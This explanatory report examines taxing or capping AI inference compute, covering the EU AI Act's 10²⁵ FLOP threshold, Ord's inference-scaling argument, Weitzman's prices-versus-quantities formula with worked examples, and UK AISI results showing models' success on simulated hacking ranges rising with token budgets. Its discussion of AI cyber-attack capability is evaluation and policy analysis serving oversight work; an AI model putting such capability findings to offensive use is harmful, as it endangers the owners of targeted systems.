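# Pricing or capping inference compute: fees, taxes, limits and licensed quotas for AI use

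## What is inference compute, and why might its use be regulated?

Inference compute is the computing power that a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model uses when someone runs it. The computing power used to make the model is called training compute. For years, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, improved performance mainly by using more computing power for training. Since OpenAI announced its "reasoning" model o1 in September 2024, they have also improved it by using more computing power each time the model runs. The same model often does a task better when it has more computing power.

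Regulators have reason to care about inference compute if more of it improves dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. A government or an AI company could then try to limit the harm by charging a fee or tax on each unit of inference, or by restricting use through a cap, licence or quota. The best-known rules for powerful models are instead based on how much computing power went into training.

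### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model is used for inference, which means computing replies to users' prompts.

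Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average a little less than a word in English. Providers usually sell inference by the token. Each token a model writes takes another pass through its network, so a 2,000-token reply needs roughly twenty times the computation of a 100-token reply.

A single request uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train the system. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, the total inference compute of a system deployed at scale can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

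### One long attempt or many parallel ones

Suppose a programmer gives a model an inference budget of 200,000 tokens to find and fix a software bug. The programmer can use the whole budget on one long attempt, in which the model writes out its reasoning and backtracks when an idea fails, or run 20 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keep the best. Developers also combine the two approaches, letting the model branch at promising points and drop the branches that fail.

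If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance and 100 attempts give 99%. Real attempts by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true gain is usually smaller. The user must also be able to recognise a right answer. This is fairly easy for a software repair, which passes its tests or fails them, and for a break-in to a computer, which either works or does not. It is hard for a business plan, and a good one may be missed among the bad.

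### Rules that look at training compute

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers may contest this presumption. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold when changes in technology require it.

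*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several good reasons for basing thresholds on training compute: a developer can estimate it in advance, an authority can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs.

The 10²⁵ presumption is current law. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and their enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It rolled back nothing already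 in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the regulation.

The Act counts computation that enhances a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this broadly. If a developer has a model generate 100 samples of private training data and keeps only the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total under the guidelines. Compute used to run the model for users after release does not count. A model has the same training compute whether it answers in a second or reasons for a day, so it falls on the same side of the threshold in both cases.

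### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that this omission weakens the whole approach. Thresholds work because more training compute has meant more capable models. But Ord cites work suggesting that ten times the inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute (pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training). With enough inference compute, a model below the threshold could then perform like one above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

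The numbers follow from a rule of thumb in Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, so the sum is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 27.

Someone who cares about only a handful of tasks could multiply the inference budget by 100,000 for those alone. This changes who gains from stealing a model's weights. Ord points out that a thief who wants to run a large service still faces the inference bill, so the theft is worth less than before. But someone who wants a few good answers, for instance on how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, has more models to choose from.

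The reach of the argument is disputed. Ord notes that current techniques often hit plateaus, beyond which more inference brings no improvement. In the February 2025 text, inference scaling threatened to "break" governance by training thresholds, but in the October text it would "complicate" it. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument against benchmark data and found plateaus in every release period. To reach the same score on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 14 times as many tokens as models trained with around 10²⁵. On that evidence, using more inference to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute is feasible, but making up for three, as in Ord's example, looks like an extreme case.

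Developers can also use inference during training, which Ord treats separately from inference at deployment because the consequences differ. The developer gives a model a large amount of inference compute, keeps its best answers, trains a new model to produce answers of that quality without the extra compute, and repeats the cycle. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and its weights came to hold part of the benefit of that inference. Its final version reached an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, which is professional strength, without search.

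The EU threshold covers this kind of inference, since generating private training data counts toward the total. Ord worries about timing, because the Act's duties apply when a provider places a model on the EU market, and a company might build much stronger models before anyone outside knew of them. This gap may be narrower than it looked in 2025. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public. A fee or cap on users restricts inference only at deployment, so it cannot remove an ability that a model has already gained in training.

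Regulators could count inference compute as well as training compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) calls it prudent to include inference in any compute-based measure of performance. Ord sees a serious difficulty with this. A training threshold classifies a model as potentially dangerous or not, but if inference also counts, the classification depends on what a particular user does with the model. Ord suggests that regulators could instead set a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make use of long reasoning, or test models for dangerous abilities using large amounts of inference compute. A fee or cap goes further than either option because it regulates the use itself.

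### The "Inference Gap"

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), restates the problem as three gaps. In "threshold decoupling", a developer combines a model below the training threshold with heavy inference, and so gets frontier performance without falling under the stricter rules. In "evaluation staleness", testers examine a model at one inference budget and customers then run it at a higher one. In "reasoning opacity", outsiders often cannot see a model's intermediate reasoning, and what they do see may not reflect what produced the answer. The paper applies the criticism to AI companies' own safety policies as well as to the EU Act.

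The paper's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can be very capable, but weaker evidence about inference in particular, because o1 also reasons at length and better training methods could explain part of the match. The claim about stale evaluations also needs qualifying, because Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute. That requirement helps mainly with models above the threshold.

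Caparelli Piochi's most useful addition is about agents, which are systems that carry out a job over many steps with tools such as web search. A single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with extended reasoning. A cybersecurity agent might look harmless when testers examine single calls at a standard compute budget, but behave very differently once it can probe a target, test an attack and try again.

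The proposed remedies are to declare the largest reasoning budget a deployment allows, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. These measures all produce information, but none would make users use less compute. The case for reducing use rests on a further economic argument.

### Harm that the user does not pay for

A user deciding whether to buy more inference weighs what it is worth to them against what it costs them. This comparison leaves out damage to other people, which economists call an external harm, or externality.

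Suppose a million tokens cost a provider $10 to supply, the provider sells them at cost, and a user would pay up to $12. The marginal private value, which is what this extra unit is worth to the user minus the cost of supplying it, is $2, so the user buys. Now suppose using them carries a one in 100 million chance of contributing to a cyberattack that costs strangers $500 million. The marginal harm, which is the expected damage to others from the same unit, is $5, so on average the purchase harms others more than it benefits the user. This can happen without a malicious user if an agent with a large budget sometimes goes wrong.

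The $5 is an average, and the harm may vary widely between users. If most users do no harm and a few do a great deal, a $5 charge is too high for most users and far too low for the few who do the harm.

Inference markets have a second fault, which is easy to confuse with external harm. *Test-Time Compute Games*, by Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, shows that providers who charge by the amount of compute used have an incentive to use more of it even when it adds little to the quality of the answer. This harms customers, who can at least change providers, whereas external harm falls on people who had no part in the sale, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

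### The instruments

A fee is a charge per unit of inference, set to change behaviour. If a government adds a $5 fee to each million tokens in the example above, the user who values them at $12 stops buying, while another who values them at $20 keeps buying. Ordinary commercial prices, even high ones, are not fees in this sense.

A cap is a fixed upper limit. For example, a provider might allow each customer 100 million tokens a month, even if the customer would pay for more.

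A licensed quota allows a named holder to use a set amount of inference compute under set conditions. For example, a software company might receive 5 billion tokens a year to search its own code for weaknesses, as long as it keeps logs and does not resell the tokens.

Tradable permits divide a total cap into shares that holders can buy and sell. If a government caps total inference for a year, a provider that holds permits for 10 trillion tokens but needs only 8 trillion can sell the remaining 2 trillion to a competitor. Trading sets the price of the permits without changing the cap.

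With structured access, the provider keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use it, for what and how much. It might offer small compute budgets to the public and reserve large ones for security firms it has vetted. Fees, caps and quotas can all work under this arrangement. No provider can control the use of open-weight models in this way, because anyone can download their parameters and run them.

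### Four levels

Each of these rules needs a level at which to apply. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Level | What the rule counts | Example of a cap | How someone could keep to it and still scale up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Inference spent on one job | 1 million tokens per job | Split the job into smaller ones |
| User | One customer's inference over a period | 100 million tokens a month | Open more accounts, or use several providers |
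| Provider | All inference that one company supplies | 50 trillion tokens a month | Move to a provider with room to spare |
| Total | All inference in a country or group of countries | 1,000 trillion tokens a year | Take a larger share of the total |

The level at which a rule applies matters as much as the choice between a price and a quantity limit. A cap per task restricts one long attempt, which is hard to divide, but barely restricts parallel attempts, which a user can submit as separate jobs. Agents make a task hard to define, because a regulator must decide whether 300 calls in pursuit of one goal are one task or 300. Fees that rise with the size of the task have the same problem, but a flat fee per token avoids it because the user pays the same total however the work is divided.

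A dangerous task can go ahead without breaching a cap on total inference compute. A task that takes 10 million tokens, for example, uses one part in 100 million of the yearly total in the table. Caps on the total suit harms that grow with the overall amount of AI work, such as a sudden shock when a developer can run a great many copies of a new model at once. Ord observes that the number of copies depends on how much inference each one needs, so if every task takes 100 times more, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

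## When does a fee work better than a cap under uncertainty?

Whatever level a rule applies to, the regulator must choose between setting a price and setting a quantity. Economists usually start from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which reduced the choice to one short formula. The article covers the control of any single economic activity, with pollution as one example, and it later became the standard reference in debates over carbon taxes. Its main result is that a fee does better when the harm from each additional unit of use rises more slowly than the unit's private value falls, and a cap does better when the harm rises faster.

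Economists tended to prefer prices and other people tended to prefer direct limits, but Weitzman began from the position that there was no good general argument for either preference. Companies, for instance, almost never use internal prices to allocate resources among their own divisions, though they are free to do so.

### With full knowledge, the two are equivalent

Suppose a regulator knows everything about an inference market. Let Q be the amount of inference used, in units of ten million tokens, with all values in dollars. The marginal private value of the next unit is 100 − Q. The fiftieth unit is therefore worth $50 to its user beyond the cost of supplying it, and without any rule people stop at 100 units. The marginal harm is 20 + 0.25Q, so each unit does at least $20 of expected damage to other people, and the damage per unit grows as use grows. (All the numbers are invented.)

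More use is worthwhile as long as the private value of a unit exceeds its harm. The two are equal, at $36, when 100 − Q = 20 + 0.25Q, which gives Q = 64. The regulator can either cap use at 64 units or charge a fee of $36 per unit. With the fee, users will stop at 64 because the next unit is worth less to them than the fee.

A regulator needs to know the same two curves to find the right fee as to find the right cap. Weitzman therefore rejected the common argument that prices require less information.

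### What changes under uncertainty

In practice, the regulator announces a rule before knowing how much users will value inference, and must then keep it for a while. If demand is stronger than expected, users facing the $36 fee buy more than 64 units and stop when another unit is worth exactly $36 to them. Under the cap, they still get 64 units, and the last of these is now worth more than $36. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a fixed price stabilises marginal cost and lets the quantity vary, while a fixed quantity does the opposite.

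When demand rises, a fixed fee lets use grow too much, because the fee stays the same while each further unit does more harm than the last. A cap allows no growth, even though some would be worthwhile. The fee works better if the harm from each extra unit hardly rises, because the ideal increase in use is then close to what users choose under the fee. If that harm rises steeply, the ideal increase is close to zero, so the cap works better.

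### Deriving the formula

To make this exact, write the two curves in general form:

marginal private value = a − bQ + ε

marginal harm = h + dQ

Here b is how fast private value falls with each unit, and d is how fast harm rises. The demand shock ε averages zero and has variance s², the average of its square. Users know the shock when they buy, but the regulator sets the rule without knowing it.

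The regulator does best by aiming for the point where the expected curves cross, Q* = (a − h)/(b + d). It sets either a cap of Q* or a fee of t = a − bQ*, which equals the marginal harm at Q*.

Under the fee, users buy until a − bQ + ε = t. Solving for Q gives Q* + ε/b, so a shock of ε changes use by ε/b units compared with the cap. (A negative shock means fewer units, and the same algebra holds.)

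The first of those extra units is worth t + ε to its user and the last is worth t, so on average they are worth t + ε/2. The extra private value is

(t + ε/2) × ε/b = tε/b + ε²/(2b)

The first extra unit does harm of t and the last does t + dε/b, which averages t + dε/(2b). The extra harm is

(t + dε/(2b)) × ε/b = tε/b + dε²/(2b²)

When the harm is subtracted from the value, the terms in t cancel. Averaging over the possible shocks replaces ε² with s², and the expected advantage of the fee over the cap is

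Δ = s²/(2b) − ds²/(2b²) = s²(b − d)/(2b²)

The first term is the gain from letting use follow demand. The second is the extra harm from letting use vary when harm is curved, since a rise in use adds more harm than an equal fall removes. The fee is better when b is larger than d, and the cap is better when d is larger. The size of the shocks affects how much the choice matters, but not which instrument is better.

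Weitzman's equation 20 looks different because it describes a desirable good, such as clean air, with production cost C and benefit B:

Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

For a harmful activity, the "good" is restraint, meaning inference that people forgo. Its cost is the private value they give up, and its benefit is the harm that others avoid. Karp and Traeger (2018) make the same translation for carbon in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, showing that the marginal benefit of emitting equals the marginal cost of cutting emissions. So C″, the rate at which the marginal cost of restraint rises, is b; B″, the rate at which its marginal benefit changes, is −d; and σ² is s². Substituting these into equation 20 gives the formula above.

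### A worked example

In the earlier market, where private value is 100 − Q, demand now shifts up or down by $10 with equal probability, so s² = 100. The table compares the earlier harm curve with a much steeper one, 20 + 4Q, which lowers the optimum to 16 units and raises the fee to $84. "Net benefit" is total private value minus total harm.

| Marginal harm | Demand shock | Best level of use | Use under fee | Use under cap | Net benefit under fee | Net benefit under cap |
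|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 0.25Q | +10 | 72 | 74 | 64 | $3,237.50 | $3,200 |
| 20 + 0.25Q | −10 | 56 | 54 | 64 | $1,957.50 | $1,920 |
| 20 + 4Q | +10 | 18 | 26 | 16 | $650 | $800 |
| 20 + 4Q | −10 | 14 | 6 | 16 | $330 | $480 |

With the gentle harm curve, the fee misses the best level by 2 units and the cap misses it by 8. The fee's advantage is 100 × (1 − 0.25)/2 = +$37.50. With the steep curve, the fee misses by 8 units and the cap by 2, and the fee's advantage is 100 × (1 − 4)/2 = −$150.

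Choosing the wrong instrument matters more under the steep curve. Choosing the fee there gives up almost a quarter of the average net benefit of $640, while choosing the cap under the gentle curve gives up about 1.5% of $2,560.

### Large harm is not the same as steep harm

The height of the harm curve, h, affects how strict the fee or cap should be, but it does not appear in the formula and so does not affect which of them to use. Very serious harms therefore do not always call for a cap.

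In the earlier cyberattack example, the expected harm was $5 per million tokens, or $50 per unit of ten million. The possible damage is enormous, but each unit adds the same amount of risk, so the expected harm stays at $50 per unit however many units people use, and d is zero. A $50 fee then produces the right amount of use at every level of demand: 60 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. A cap of 50 units is off by 10 units in both cases, and the fee's advantage is $50 on average.

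Caps suit harms that jump once use passes some point. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of attack that just overcomes a given defence. Another is an emergency airlift that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest operators, but too few might come, so Weitzman thought ordering the flights would be better despite the waste. An inference example might be a week in which software maintainers can repair only 100 newly discovered weaknesses. Any others would stay open to attackers, so the harm per discovery would rise sharply past 100.

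felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a 2026 blog post, uses this distinction to assign catastrophic AI risks to caps and unemployment to taxes, which is right only if catastrophic risk really does jump as the use of computing power grows.

The slope also depends on what the rule counts. Harm might rise steeply with the inference used on one task and hardly at all with a country's total, or the reverse. A regulator applying the formula to a per-task rule needs the per-task curves.

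### Why uncertainty about harm drops out

People disagree far more about the harm from inference than about its market value. In Weitzman's model, this disagreement does not favour a cap over a fee, provided the uncertainty about harm is unrelated to the uncertainty about demand.

Suppose that marginal harm may turn out $15 higher or lower than expected. At 64 units, total harm then rises or falls by $960, far more than any difference between the instruments so far. Users do not bear the harm, so they do not react to this change under either rule. Under the fee, they sometimes use 10 units more than the cap would allow and sometimes 10 fewer. If the harm shock is independent of demand, high harm is equally likely in both cases, so the effects cancel on average and the fee's advantage stays at $37.50.

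The same holds for uncertainty about how steep the harm curve is, except that the average slope still matters, so a small chance of a sharp threshold can make the cap the better choice. If there is a 90% chance that d is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 15, the expected slope is 1.59. This is larger than b, so the cap is better by about $30, even though the harm curve is probably almost flat.

### When demand and harm rise together

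The cancelling fails if demand and harm tend to move together. Let k be the covariance of the two shocks, which is positive when high demand usually comes with high harm. The extra units bought under the fee, ε/b, are then more harmful than average, and the fee loses a further k/b:

Δ = s²(b − d)/(2b²) − k/b

Weitzman gave a version of this in a footnote. Suppose marginal harm in the example is $5 higher when demand is $10 higher and $5 lower when demand is $10 lower, so that k = 50. With the gentle harm curve, the best level of use is now 68 units when demand is high and 60 when it is low. The fee still gives 74 and 54, and the cap still gives 64. The fee's advantage over the cap falls from $37.50 to −$12.50, so the cap is now better, even though neither slope has changed.

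*Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996) developed the case, and *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* (Karp, 2025) gives a convenient way to write it. Let W be d/b, the ratio of the slopes, and let λ be k/s², the expected rise in marginal harm for each dollar by which demand rises. The fee is better only if 1 − 2λ is greater than W. In the example λ is 0.5, so 1 − 2λ is zero and the fee is not better. If λ is above 0.5, a cap is better even when harm is completely flat.

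In climate policy, the choice between a tax and a cap can depend on this term. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that a few years' emissions add little to the total, so the marginal harm is nearly flat over any regulatory period. Weitzman and most other economists therefore concluded that a carbon tax beats a cap. Karp and Traeger accept that marginal harm is nearly flat but dispute the conclusion. An unexpectedly good clean technology lowers the cost of cutting emissions now and for years afterwards. Future emissions fall, which reduces the damage a tonne emitted today will do, so costs and damages move together. The effect is stronger if the technology spreads slowly, because then most of the savings come later. Karp and Traeger find that caps do better for some plausible parameters.

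Karp argues that positive correlation should be treated as the normal case for pollutants that build up over time. That argument does not apply directly to inference, because cyberattacks do not accumulate as carbon dioxide does. But there is another reason to expect positive correlation. If an improved model makes each token more useful for both ordinary work and attacks, demand and harm will rise together, and a fixed fee will let use expand when it is most dangerous. The correlation could also be negative. A newly discovered weakness in common software might lead thousands of companies to buy inference to repair their systems, making the average unit less harmful than usual. With k = −50 instead of 50, the fee's advantage would be $87.50.

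### Many independent users

The analysis so far has treated the market as a single user. With many users, a fee has a further advantage over separate fixed caps, because those who turn out to value inference most buy more of it and the others buy less. A regulator setting individual caps does not know in advance which users will value it most.

Weitzman worked out the case of n similar users whose shocks have a correlation of ρ with one another. In terms of harm, the fee's advantage is

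Δₙ = s²/(2b) − ds²/(2b²) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

where s² is now the variance of each user's shock and b and d still describe the whole market. If all users receive the same shock, ρ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the original formula returns. If the shocks are independent, the bracket shrinks to 1/n. High demand from some users offsets low demand from others, total use barely moves under the fee, and the steepness of harm matters much less.

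With the steep harm curve, a fee was $150 worse than a cap, but with 100 independent users it is $48 better than 100 separate caps. The fee remains better until the correlation between users reaches about 0.24. Inference users are probably not that independent, since a better model or cheaper chips would affect most of them at once.

Most of this advantage disappears if the regulator issues tradable permits instead, a solution Weitzman credited to the economist J. H. Dales. Permits move to the users who value them most, just as inference does under a fee, so the choice is again between fixing a price and fixing a total. For the 100 independent users, the average shock has a variance of only 1, so the fee's advantage over tradable permits is 1 × (1 − 4)/2 = −$1.50. The $48 therefore came mainly from how the caps divided inference among users.

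Karp shows that trading works less well when there are few permit holders, because each bids less than its permits are worth to keep the price down, and some permits end up with the wrong holders. A permit market with only a handful of AI companies would have this problem. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* adds that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones if the traded goods are not perfect substitutes. Inference tokens could well be imperfect substitutes, since a token spent looking for software weaknesses and a token spent summarising a meeting carry different risks.

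### Fees that go badly wrong

Weitzman thought that prices could be "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often" than quantities. In the formula, for given demand shocks, a fee's advantage over a cap is limited, but its disadvantage grows without limit as the harm curve gets steeper. With b = 1 and s² = 100, the advantage is at most $50, which occurs when the harm curve is completely flat.

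A fee can also fail because private value is too flat. When b is small, many units are worth almost the same to users, so a slight change in demand changes use a lot. If b falls from 1 to 0.1 in the gentle case, the best expected level of use is about 229 units, but actual use under the fee is either 129 or 329. The fee's advantage falls from +$37.50 to −$750. This could happen with automated work. A company with a million identical jobs, each earning the same small profit, will run all of them if the fee is slightly below that profit and none if it is slightly above. Weitzman observed that a price cannot control an activity whose marginal cost is completely flat.

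If the regulator is unsure how strongly users respond to price, the case for a cap improves further. Weitzman represented this by multiplying the expected response by a random factor with an average of 1 and variance δ², independent of the demand shock. The result is

Δ = s²[b − d(1 + δ²)]/(2b²)

If users are equally likely to respond half as strongly as expected or one and a half times as strongly, δ² is 0.25. The fee's advantage then drops slightly with the gentle curve, from $37.50 to about $34. It drops more with the steep curve, where a cap was already better, from −$150 to −$200.

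Weitzman's warning assumes that the size of the demand shocks is fixed, but a cap also causes large losses when demand is very hard to predict. With the gentle curve, increasing the shocks from ±10 to ±30 raises the fee's advantage ninefold, to $337.50. A cap on a technology whose use may double or triple within a year could leave a lot of valuable work undone.

### When the regulator has no reliable probabilities

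All of these calculations assume that the regulator can attach probabilities to the possible shocks. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, considers a regulator that cannot. It judges each policy by its worst expected result across a set of probability distributions that fit the evidence. If the evidence gives only ranges for the costs of restraint and their slope, the best cap does at least as well as the best fee. The cap does strictly better if the regulator is unsure how people will respond to the fee and knows only that the slope is positive.

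The same reasoning applies to inference. In the worst case for a cap, users lose as much private value as the evidence allows. A fee set at the matching level can do just as badly, because it leads to the same amount of use in that case. But if private value is nearly flat below the intended level of use, the fee can also drive out much more inference than the regulator intended, including many units whose value was greater than their harm.

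Hill applied this to climate change and asked 14 lead authors from the relevant chapter of an international assessment report what they knew about the slope. Five replied, and one of them did not believe there were any established results on it. Economists have modelled costs for climate change for decades, so estimates for inference are unlikely to be better.

How much weight a regulator should give this argument for caps depends on whether it accepts the worst-case rule, which ignores how well a policy does in every other case. In Hill's more general result, ordinary risk still counts in the way Weitzman described, and the extra argument for caps prevails only when most of the uncertainty is of a kind nobody can put probabilities on. Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, likewise finds that worst-case reasoning favours a quantity limit, including when the regulator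 does not know whether the keenest users are also the most harmful.

### What the formula assumes

Weitzman treats costs and benefits as quadratic near the optimum, which makes the marginal curves straight lines, and assumes that shocks are small and move these lines up or down without tilting them. The answer therefore depends on only a few numbers. A harm curve with a real threshold is not a straight line. The formula can still indicate that a cap is safer near the threshold, but it cannot reliably estimate how much safer.

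The cap must also bind. Karp explicitly assumes that, in every case considered, users would exceed the cap if they could and nobody's use falls to zero. This condition can easily fail when regulation is light. Suppose marginal harm is a flat $5, so the target is 95 units. When demand is low, users want only 90 units and the cap has no effect. The formula gives the fee an advantage of $50, but the true figure is $31.25. If the regulator raises the cap to 105, which restrains use only when demand is high, the advantage shrinks to $6.25. A cap meant to stop unusual surges can therefore perform almost as well as a fee.

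Another assumption is that the regulator sends one fixed signal, either a price or a quantity. Weitzman admitted that there is no theoretical reason to consider only these two. A rule that specified a different fee or cap for every possible state of demand and harm would remove the problem. But it would be expensive to write, hard to understand, and out of date by the time it was finished, and it would depend on facts that only the users know. Simpler mixtures, such as a fee with an upper limit on use, can do at least as well as either instrument alone.

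Finally, the fee or cap has to stay in place for some time. If a regulator could adjust its rule continuously and users responded at once, there would be no difference between fees and caps. In the 2018 paper, Weitzman had in mind a regulatory cycle of perhaps five to ten years, which is reasonable for power stations but very long for AI models. The formula therefore fits a tax rate or national cap written into law better than it fits an AI company's prices and usage limits, which the company can change overnight.

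## How does the risk of harm change as the inference budget grows?

The choice between a fee and a cap depends largely on d, the rate at which marginal harm rises with use. Nobody has measured d directly for inference, but researchers have measured something close to it, namely how often models succeed at dangerous tasks, or at harmless tasks that need similar skills, as their token budgets grow. Most of this evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and most of it concerns hacking.

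### Equal gains from each doubling

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Both gave models private hacking exercises in closed test systems, with far larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. When a model's working memory filled up, software condensed the earlier work so the model could continue.

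AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of its tasks at a limit of 50 million tokens but not at 10 million. Older models gained little from larger budgets because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget.

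When each doubling of the token budget brings the same gain, each extra token adds less as the budget grows. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helps as much as going from 2 million to 4 million, but takes 12.5 times as many extra tokens.

### Seven benchmarks compared

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the pattern holds outside hacking. It tested 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI took five public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Ten took AISI's 71 short hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five attempted The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. The limits counted all the tokens a model read or wrote, including its reasoning.

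Each model made five attempts at each task. It could submit many answers within an attempt, and one correct answer counted as success. On the public benchmarks, the researchers ran every task both with and without feedback on whether the model's answers were right.

The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the study's limit. The last column gives that gain per doubling of the budget.

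| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (upper end) | Limit in the study | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 |
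| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 |

The gains in programming are small partly because testers already use large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two programming benchmarks rose by about 25% over a lower range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The averages also hide large differences between models, especially on FrontierMath, where the study used only 12 problems.

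On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its skill, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. This is partly supported by results on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not. Hacking provides such feedback automatically, so it is among the abilities most likely to improve with a larger budget.

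More compute may still be useful in medicine despite the plateau on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of good answers rose from 50% to 78%, though this helps only someone who can tell which answer is best.

### Tasks that need a minimum budget

An average can look smooth even when results on individual tasks jump suddenly. For example, The Last Ones is a "cyber range", a simulated network for practising attacks, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

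AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Thirty million tokens was the lowest budget that had worked by then, but a more efficient model could need less.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task. Tokens rose with human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needed between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the exponent implies, so it is only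 a rough guide.

This relationship helps explain the smooth curves. Each task requires a minimum budget, so each increase in the limit allows models to complete another group of longer tasks. AISI measures the effect by the length of hacking task, in the time a human would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the newest models in its July 2026 analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14.

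Extra tokens do not always make up for missing skill. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled, although each run could use 100 million tokens.

### Newer models need smaller budgets

Newer models have overtaken the ones used to produce these curves. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 80% of hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview, released seven months later, solved all six of AISI's longest exercises on every attempt with the same budget. Each of those exercises takes an expert about eight hours or more.

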